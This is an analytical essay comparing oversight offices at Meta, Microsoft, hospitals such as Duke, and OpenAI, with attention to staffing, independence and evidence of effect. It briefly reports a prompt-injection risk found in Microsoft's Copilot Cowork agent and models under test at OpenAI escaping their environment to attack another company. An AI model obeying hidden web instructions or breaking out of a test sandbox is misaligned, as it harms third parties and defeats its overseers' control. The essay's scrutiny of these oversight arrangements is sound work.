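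The board's oversight also changed. In 2019 the FTC promised that the privacy committee would have a "sole focus", but by 2024 the committee's duties also covered young users, content and AI, according to Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024). In June 2025 a combined committee replaced it. Under Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), its members also oversee the company's accounts, tax and cybersecurity. The merger is probably lawful, since the order let the company give the job to an existing committee and the directors still control the removal of the compliance officers and the assessor. But they have less time for privacy than directors who handled only privacy.

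### What changes when AI does the checking

Software can apply the same rule to a thousand products without the fatigue or career pressure that can affect human reviewers. It can also scan code for violations that a person reading a form would miss. Meta uses AI for these scans too, and they may well be the best part of the new system.

The questionnaire is the weak point. If Instagram's developers write that the phone analyses the photos, but forget to mention that it sends descriptions of them to Meta, the software may approve the feature based on an incomplete account. An experienced reviewer might have asked what data leaves the phone, but automation removes the informal conversation in which some of these omissions come out.

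When software applies a badly written rule, it gets every similar case wrong until somebody notices, whereas a careless human reviewer gets only some of them wrong. If software handled 90% of 1,800 reviews a month and wrongly approved 1% of those, it would make about 16 faulty approvals a month. Human reviewers might do worse, but Meta does not appear to have published an error rate for them or for the software.

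Banks would treat the review software as a model and validate it. Meta could do the same by giving experienced staff a random sample of the automated approvals, without telling them what the software had decided, and counting how often they would have decided differently. This would require enough experienced reviewers, which is a reason to be cautious about cutting them.

The FTC's order doesn't require a person to carry out each review, so automating reviews doesn't by itself violate it. But Meta must test its safeguards every year, and the assessor must evaluate any safeguard Meta changes and explain why the evidence is sufficient. The assessor is therefore well placed to find out whether the software works, though the public may see little more of that assessment than it saw of Protiviti's first one.

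### Do privacy officers change companies?

Researchers disagree about whether even a well-staffed privacy office changes what a company does. Ari Waldman, a law professor, is pessimistic. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), he interviewed scores of technology industry workers and studied internal company documents. He found that many privacy staff sincerely cared about their work, but that their employers defined privacy narrowly, reduced legal duties to forms and checklists, and kept the staff from questioning the data collection the business depended on. As a result, their work made that collection look responsible without limiting it much.

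Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers, along with regulators and others, in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. In the United States and Germany, they found senior officers with access to top management and a say in strategy. These officers placed privacy specialists in business units, who could influence a product while its design was still easy to change.

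Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman partly because of their methods. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers known as leaders in their field, so their study is better evidence of what a privacy officer can achieve than of what most do. Those officers may also have overrated their own influence, as people tend to. Waldman heard more from the people who design products, but his sample wasn't random either, and he could not observe what the same companies would have built without privacy staff.

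Bamberger and Mulligan think specialists inside business units gain influence, while Waldman thinks the business absorbs them. Meta has such specialists. It also has the kind of senior officer Bamberger and Mulligan would want, with direct access to the board's committee and strong protection from removal. Its reusable requirements could bring privacy into a product's design from the start, or become the sort of checklist Waldman describes.

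The public evidence fits Waldman's account somewhat better, because most of the evidence in the programme's favour comes from Meta and concerns money, staff and procedures. The best evidence against his account would be a record of profitable features that Meta changed or abandoned because its reviewers objected. The statements and quarterly reports that the order requires should contain some of this, but they go to Zuckerberg, the assessor and, if it asks, the FTC.

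## Microsoft: a responsible AI office created by choice

The FTC ordered Meta to rebuild its privacy programme, but no regulator ordered Microsoft to set up an office for responsible AI, the industry's usual name for work on making AI fair, safe and accountable. Laws such as the EU's AI Act now require some of the documents that Microsoft's programme produces, but the office exists because the company wants it. Microsoft could shrink or close it, as it has already done to one team with a similar purpose.

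### Rules, reviewers and champions

The programme at first had two central bodies. In a company statement quoted in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), Microsoft named them as the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee. Aether gives advice, and the office writes the rules and reviews the riskiest uses of AI.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger structure. A Responsible AI Council, co-led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. Below them, leaders in each division work with "champions", employees in product groups who help their colleagues apply the rules. The programme's leaders also meet regularly with a board committee. This description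 does not mention Aether.

In the Three Lines Model, the champions would be first line and the Office of Responsible AI would be second line. The Council is harder to place because its members run the businesses whose products the office reviews.

The rules are in the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft first wrote in 2019 and redesigned in the past year. Product teams must identify a system's risks, measure them and reduce them. Core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, with extra ones for particular cases, such as agents that carry out tasks for a user or chatbots that users might become emotionally attached to. The Standard now also covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, and staff may not deploy any that fall into a restricted category.

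Microsoft publishes many figures about the programme, all self-reported. For example, it says 99% of employees have completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI. But its description of the programme's structure gives neither the office's headcount nor its budget, so outsiders can't compare what Microsoft spends on oversight with what it spends on AI.

### How the reviews work

Microsoft treats an AI product as a "sensitive use" if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that helps decide who gets health care first would qualify, as would cameras in public places that could discourage people from joining a protest.

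Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in Microsoft 365, qualified because it can act for the user. The sensitive uses team worked with Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, to identify the main risks. One was that the agent might obey instructions hidden in a web page. The developers then tested Cowork and added safeguards. It must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

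So the reviewers saw Cowork before launch, when their advice could still change it. But the developers tested their own product, and Microsoft reports only that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks. It gives no scores and doesn't say what it was comparing them with.

The company handled more than 450 sensitive use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of all it has handled since 2019. Over the same year it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about ten every working day. To cope with this volume, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply. Like Meta's questionnaire, this system relies on developers to leave nothing out. Microsoft has added quality checks but doesn't report how often they find mistakes.

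It also doesn't report, alongside these counts, how many products its reviewers refused or delayed. It describes the office's part in sensitive use reviews mostly as guidance, and doesn't explain who decides when a product team disagrees. In one of its case studies, the developers of an image generator put safety ahead of convenience by making the filter for pictures of children stricter, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures. However, the developers seem to have made that choice themselves.

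### The ethics and society team

Microsoft once had a separate ethics and society team, which helped designers work out what the office's principles meant for their products. Its engineers, designers and philosophers created a role-playing game in which product teams imagined the harm their designs might do. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on employees' accounts and a recording of a meeting, reports that the team had roughly 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022. On 6 March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company, managers told the remaining members on a video call that the team was closing.

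John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the first cut to the team in October. He said that Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said the team's work was moving into the product teams, and most of its members moved to other jobs at Microsoft. After the closure, the company said, without giving figures, that it had increased the number of people responsible for this work over six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI.

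If that is right, Microsoft may have been spending more on responsible AI overall while it closed the team. The closure is better evidence of which spending was secure than of how much Microsoft spent in total. Microsoft kept the office that wrote the rules and dropped the team that questioned designs, just as it was starting its most important AI launches. It could easily have afforded both. By then it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year.

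The team had recently shown that it could find problems. In 2022 Microsoft researchers tested Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool. They found that an artist's name and a word such as "painting" were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. In a memo, the team warned that the tool could harm artists and Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. The company replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

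A legal mandate might not have saved the team's jobs, as Homeland Security's civil rights office had one and still lost nearly all its staff. But Homeland Security had to defend its cuts in court, while Microsoft didn't have to explain its layoffs to anyone. Platformer was the first to report them, according to *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023).

### Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes snapshots of almost everything on a user's screen and makes them searchable. It could help a user find a page about a hotel they read last month, but a thief who got into the computer could search the snapshots too.

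Outsiders quickly saw the danger. One critic, quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs*, warned on 22 May that malware could expose journalists' sources to oppressive governments. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that a program could easily read the stored data. HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns* quotes him saying this took only "very basic SQLite parsing". SQLite is a common database format that many free tools can open.

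Microsoft responded in June with three changes. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, users would have to confirm their identity with Windows Hello (the system's face, fingerprint or PIN check), and the data would get more protection. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft withdrew the broad preview and decided to start with volunteer testers (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). The delay lasted almost a year, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Recall Criticised Again As New Tool Exposes Potential Data Risks*.

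Microsoft doesn't appear to have published what its responsible AI reviewers examined before the announcement, or what they advised. The reviewers may have missed the problems, or raised them and been overruled. They may also have left the problems to colleagues, because a readable database and a bad default setting are security and privacy faults that have little to do with AI. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. More staff might help if the reviewers missed something, but not if managers overruled them.

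The redesign fixed much, but not all, of what critics had found. Recall now encrypts its data and decrypts it inside a protected part of the computer. In March 2026 Hagenah reported to Microsoft that he could insert code into the Windows program that receives the decrypted data and copy the data from there without administrator rights. He considered the protected area strong but the program next to it weak. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft replied that the attack requires access as the logged-in user and stays within Recall's documented design. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports that the company also pointed to a time limit on each authorised session.

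Microsoft has a point, since malicious software running in a user's account can already read most of that user's files. But Recall makes the same break-in much more harmful by adding a record of things the user never chose to save, such as private messages that appeared on the screen for a few seconds.

The company had a commercial reason to fix Recall. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Provides Update on Recall, Addresses Complaints*, Pavan Davuluri, the Microsoft executive who announced the June changes, wrote that people "have to trust it" to get its full value. No survey seems to have measured whether Windows users' trust fell after the announcement or recovered after the redesign.

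Microsoft argues in general terms in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that trustworthy AI is good for business. This business argument is probably the best protection a voluntary office has, but it works better for some people than for others. Windows users could refuse to turn Recall on, but the artists whose styles Bing Image Creator copied were not necessarily Microsoft customers, so they had less influence over the company.

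### What responsible AI staff told researchers

Two older interview studies suggest that the ethics and society team's problems were common in the industry. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They found interviewees through personal recommendations and chose people whose work directly affected AI products. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Interviewees most commonly said their employers acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. They also struggled to get credit for their work because their companies measured clicks, users and revenue.

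For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom focused on responsible AI. They found three main obstacles: product launches took priority over ethical concerns, company targets didn't measure ethics, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on to persuade colleagues. One intern had three bosses in three months. Objecting also carried personal risks, especially for staff from marginalised backgrounds. One man left his company because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and saw no protection for himself.

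A few of these interviewees worked under a more formal process, in which products labeled a "sensitive use" in an impact assessment needed a committee's approval. They mostly liked this process. Microsoft also uses the term "sensitive use", but the study keeps the companies anonymous.

Neither sample represents the industry. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, and the most frightened may have stayed silent. The interviewees could also include Microsoft employees, so the studies may not be independent of Platformer's account.

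Newer research partly revises this picture. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that companies had created specialised jobs and regular procedures for work that once depended on volunteers. Before 2022, for example, many developers had never tested a model for unfair treatment of different groups, or had done so only after a public incident. In studies since 2023, many described established tests. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

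But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building AI. Even in studies from 2024 and 2025, staff said that their teams were much smaller than the product teams and that deadlines allowed only superficial checks. The shortage of time and people found in older studies has therefore continued despite professional job titles.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which makes its critical findings somewhat more persuasive. Still, most of the reviewed studies use interviews or surveys, and only two include controlled experiments. They are good evidence of how staff see their working conditions, but weak evidence of whether better-supported teams produce safer AI.

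Deng and colleagues also found that staff often win resources by pointing to current or expected regulation. Part of an office's budget may therefore depend on regulation even if no law requires the office to exist.

### Close to the product team or at a distance

Montgomery's argument for moving the work into product teams is worth taking seriously. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff had the best experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage and could still change its direction. When they arrived after the developers had trained the model, everyone scrambled to fix it before the deadline. Product staff may also not know that a distant team exists. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six replied, and only one had. Microsoft's champions could solve both problems.

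An employee inside a product team needs the product manager's time and money, and may also need the manager's support for a promotion. If she delays a launch, her colleagues miss their targets. Champions spread across many product groups may each see only one product, so nobody notices a fault that several products share. Waldman's worry that businesses absorb their privacy staff applies here too.

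The ethics and society team was separate from the individual product teams, which made it less useful to designers than a colleague working beside them. But it was still part of Microsoft's AI organisation, so it wasn't protected from the people who wanted speed. The executive who cut it was under pressure to ship AI quickly.

Microsoft could keep the champions for design work and leave release decisions to people who don't depend on the launch, as banks are supposed to do with model validators. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran went further, recommending that people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. That would probably be unworkable in a company that reviews ten products a day, since one mistaken objection could permanently stop a good product.

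A more practical rule would let the Office of Responsible AI refuse a sensitive use and let product teams appeal. The appeal should go to the board's committee rather than to the Responsible AI Council, because Scott co-leads the Council. Montgomery attributed the breakup of the ethics and society team to demands for speed from Scott and one other executive.

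## Hospitals: committees that test AI before clinicians use it

Some hospitals have a committee that can stop doctors and nurses from using an AI tool until someone has tested it on the hospital's own patients. The work resembles model validation at banks, except that a wrong estimate can harm a patient within hours. Duke Health, a network of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, has described its committee in some detail. The history of a widely used sepsis prediction tool shows why hospitals need to run their own tests, and that a test may not be enough to get a bad tool withdrawn.

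### From request to withdrawal at Duke

Under Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers simple formulas that clinicians have agreed on as well as machine learning, so a department can't avoid review by arguing that its tool isn't AI. The committee oversaw 52 models in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. By March 2026, Duke was managing more than 100 algorithms.

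Suppose the emergency department wants software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

The department first needs a team to make the case for the software. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend including someone who knows how the clinicians work and someone who knows the tool, even when the tool comes from a vendor. A separate governance team should then review the case and, if possible, share no members with the first team. Economou directs Duke's programme.

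The team tests the software on past records and then runs a silent evaluation, in which the software scores current patients. Clinicians don't see the scores, so a wrong one can't affect treatment. The evaluation can reveal problems that don't show up in past records, such as blood test results that reach the software two hours late. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes silent evaluation as one of the four phases of Duke's framework.

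Next, reviewers look for evidence that the tool is ready for real use. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for fast-track reviews, lists what a team might submit, including a check on a small, representative group of patients (for example, by reading their charts), an assessment of the effects of missed cases and false alarms, and a monitoring plan with criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool. Setting these criteria before launch makes sense because staff who have come to depend on a tool will find it harder to agree that it has failed.

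The committee can approve a tool or turn it down. If a tool's benefits are unclear or it creates more risk than benefit, "we do not move forward", Economou told Hujber in *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*. Duke doesn't appear to have published how many tools it has turned down or who could overrule the committee. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that another large health system had deployed tools ten times, retired two and decided against deploying one. It retired the two because it no longer needed them, so those retirements don't show that the reviewers caught a fault. Refusals may be rare because departments that expect a hard review drop weak proposals before submitting them.

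Somebody has to notice if the tool goes wrong after launch. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance how many errors they will tolerate, who will pause the tool if it makes more, and how clinicians will work without it. Duke is adding a flag to its ordinary patient safety reports so that nurses can mark incidents that involved an algorithm. A clinician with AI expertise then joins the investigation.

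The flag only works if the nurse knows AI played a part. Raj Ratwani, who directs human factors research at another hospital system, MedStar Health, called a similar mechanism there "a weak solution", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A nurse might blame a busy shift for a late treatment when the software had failed to send an alert. Patients are even less likely to report the problem, since most never see the software. MedStar is working towards regular re-testing of its AI tools, which wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

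It is hard to tell how independent Duke's committee is. In 2022 its chairs were the medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer. Both were senior enough to enforce a refusal, but their main jobs probably gave them reasons to want more AI at Duke, much like the IT executives who lead AI governance in some companies. Duke doesn't seem to publish the programme's budget. Duke Health asks for donations to the medical school on its page about the programme, so some of the programme's funding may depend on donors.

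### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score every 15 minutes. Hospitals could choose a cut-off and alert staff whenever a score reached it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

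At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, which gives it a sensitivity of 33%. For every 100 sepsis cases, clinicians would have seen roughly this:

| Result | Number per 100 sepsis cases |
|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 67 |
| Patients flagged who did not have sepsis | 240 |

About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Most of the 33 flagged patients who had sepsis got antibiotics in time anyway, so the flag added little for them. Only 7 were treated late, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

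The researchers also measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher cut-off would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms, but it could not catch any of the 67 missed cases and would probably miss others. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and he thought these were too imprecise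 to mean much to a hospital or its patients. A hospital that relied on Epic's accuracy figure could easily have overlooked how Epic identified sepsis cases.

In another University of Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, according to *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024). Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so some of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

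### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's cut-off to catch 60 of every 100 sepsis cases. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published rates.

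| Health system | AUC | Cut-off needed | False alarms per 100 sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | about 400 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | about 170 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | about 180 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | about 240 |

Michigan would have missed many more sepsis cases if it had copied Emory's cut-off of 37. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet it produced more false alarms per case there than in Oregon. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, so for each case there were more patients the model could flag by mistake. Epic would have needed each hospital's data to work out these numbers.

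The results also leave out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, because the new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

Many hospitals have been slow to switch. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. All four health systems in the study had used the old version for live alerts before switching. Michigan switched around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their findings.

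The researchers had the skill and data to test the model, and they published their results in a leading medical journal, but Michigan still didn't replace it for years. The hospital may have had good reasons to wait. Perhaps it had no better tool ready, or staff had learned to use the alerts cautiously.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Most US hospitals use predictive models, but many don't report testing them. In a January 2025 paper in Health Affairs, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. They found that 65% of the hospitals surveyed, or 1,696, used predictive models connected to their medical records, according to MedTech Dive. Of these, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports.

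About 660 hospitals were using predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test. Some of those models handle billing or appointments, where a mistake is less dangerous than in a sepsis alert.

Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

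Money probably increases testing to some extent, because hospitals need people to extract the records and judge the results. But a well-managed hospital may have both a good margin and careful procedures without one causing the other, and hospitals that build their own models already employ people who can test them. Researchers could examine the effect of money better by giving some hospitals funds for testing and comparing them with similar hospitals that received none. They would also need to check whether the tests led hospitals to reject bad models, which a survey of what hospitals say they do can't establish.

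The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several possible reasons that Nong and colleagues suggested for a hospital not testing AI. A larger budget could help with two of them, cost and a lack of technical skill, but it would help less where managers underestimate the harm or think nobody requires them to test.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of US hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in their medical records systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Like chatbots at banks, these generative tools are harder to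 test than models that give a score.

### Voluntary guidance and unknown costs

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. It has seven elements, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). Under the guidance, hospitals should have several safeguards, including policies for testing AI locally and monitoring it, a way to report safety events, and a process for assessing risk and bias.

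Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. 24x7 reported that the two organisations also planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme. Local testing would probably spread faster if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, but small hospitals would then have to find the money.

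Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much this testing costs. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) advises hospitals to fit their AI governance to their resources. This is practical, but it could leave a poor hospital with a committee that can't test any AI systems.

Joyce and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement at Bryan Health, where a working group first decides which proposed tools need a full review. Five specialist groups, including clinical, legal and security staff, then each assess those tools with 12 questions. Bryan was still working out how to monitor tools after launch. Questionnaires cost much less than tests on patient records, but they would probably not have uncovered the faults that researchers found in the Epic model.

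Hospitals could also share the cost of monitoring. The American College of Radiology collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each one. Because it pools the data, it can spot a decline in performance sooner than a small hospital could alone.

### What physicians say would earn their trust

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). About 80% used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and they used it mostly to summarise research and write clinical notes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

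When the AMA asked which regulatory actions would build trust, physicians ranked clear rules on liability highest. Only lawmakers, regulators and courts can set those rules, so a hospital's committee can't provide them. Physicians have reason to want them, since suppliers of medical records software typically have contracts that leave the legal risk with hospitals and doctors, and Ratwani sees the same happening with AI. But better liability rules wouldn't make a tool more accurate, and a physician might rely more on a mediocre tool because somebody else would pay for its mistakes. The AMA also represents physicians, who would gain from such protection.

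Fierce Healthcare reports that 85% of physicians want a say in whether their practice adopts AI. A committee that includes practising clinicians could give them one.

Other answers could support either hospital or outside checks. Physicians wanted proof that tools are safe and effective, which a regulator, the vendor or the hospital could provide. According to *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* (Henry, 2025), physicians in the AMA's previous survey wanted more oversight, but that could mean oversight by a federal agency or a hospital committee. The AMA (2025) grouped "regulatory or institutional measures" together when it described its questions about trust.

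In these surveys, physicians said what they expect would raise their trust. No study seems to have compared trust among physicians at hospitals with and without a working committee, and Duke doesn't appear to have measured its own clinicians' trust before and after it set up ABCDS Oversight. Physicians' use of AI doubled while they were still asking for better safeguards, so many evidently rely on it without them.

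Some clinicians may rely on AI too much. Ratwani described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI-drafted replies, and 75% of them missed an error in the draft. Chris Lindsell, a vice dean at Duke's medical school, said in 2026 that Duke's framework ensures its use of AI is "not just trusted, but is actually trustworthy", according to Duke Health. A committee might have to make physicians trust a message-drafting tool less, for example by showing them how many errors they had missed.

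## OpenAI: safety teams competing with product for resources

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can't assume that their tests are harmless, as hospitals can when they test a sepsis tool silently. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI therefore needs people to check its tests as well as its products. These people need computing power and time, which their colleagues want for training and launching models.

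### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control future AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never got close to the promised 20%. The company's quarterly budgets gave the team a much smaller share, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

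According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. The promise could then have meant any of these:

| Reading of the promise | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 500 | 500 |
| 1% a year, with the rest at the end | 100 | 1,700 |

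According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. On the loosest reading of its promise, OpenAI could have given the team that little for three years and still kept the promise in the fourth.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team, and moved the work into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the shortage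 had existed from the start.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones, which is a defensible choice. Superalignment was also a research team rather than an oversight office, since it didn't approve products and couldn't stop launches. Its lack of chips may have slowed research that OpenAI needed, but that doesn't show that an underfunded office missed a fault.

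The case shows that a public promise does little to protect a budget if nobody defines the amount or can enforce the promise. It also affected trust among insiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

### Testing models before release

OpenAI's preparedness team is closer to an oversight function. The company formed it in 2023 to study catastrophic risks, but moved its head, Aleksander Madry, to other work less than a year later, according to *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. In December 2025 OpenAI was recruiting for the post again. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new head would run tests for dangerous capabilities and help set risk thresholds from within the company's Safety Systems organisation.

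The team tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, in one week, and some safety staff felt pressured to meet management's launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. An OpenAI representative replied that top executives fully supported the team, Sun Journal reported. He had seen that time would be tight and agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders in April. Neither account describes a danger that the hurried tests missed, so OpenAI may have been right that a week was enough. But it seems to have fitted the tests to the launch date, when it should have used the results to help decide when to launch.

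Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, much as a European organization can with advice from its DPO.

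The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisory group, which can't hold up a product that management wants to launch. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, it made the committee independent, without Altman, and announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a case in which the committee did so.

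### The warnings that executives set aside

Months before the July 2026 break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring the capabilities or security of its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, gave this account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

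A longer summary of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), describes other employees who raised similar concerns for months and found that the company ignored them or acted too slowly. They said that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. In *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

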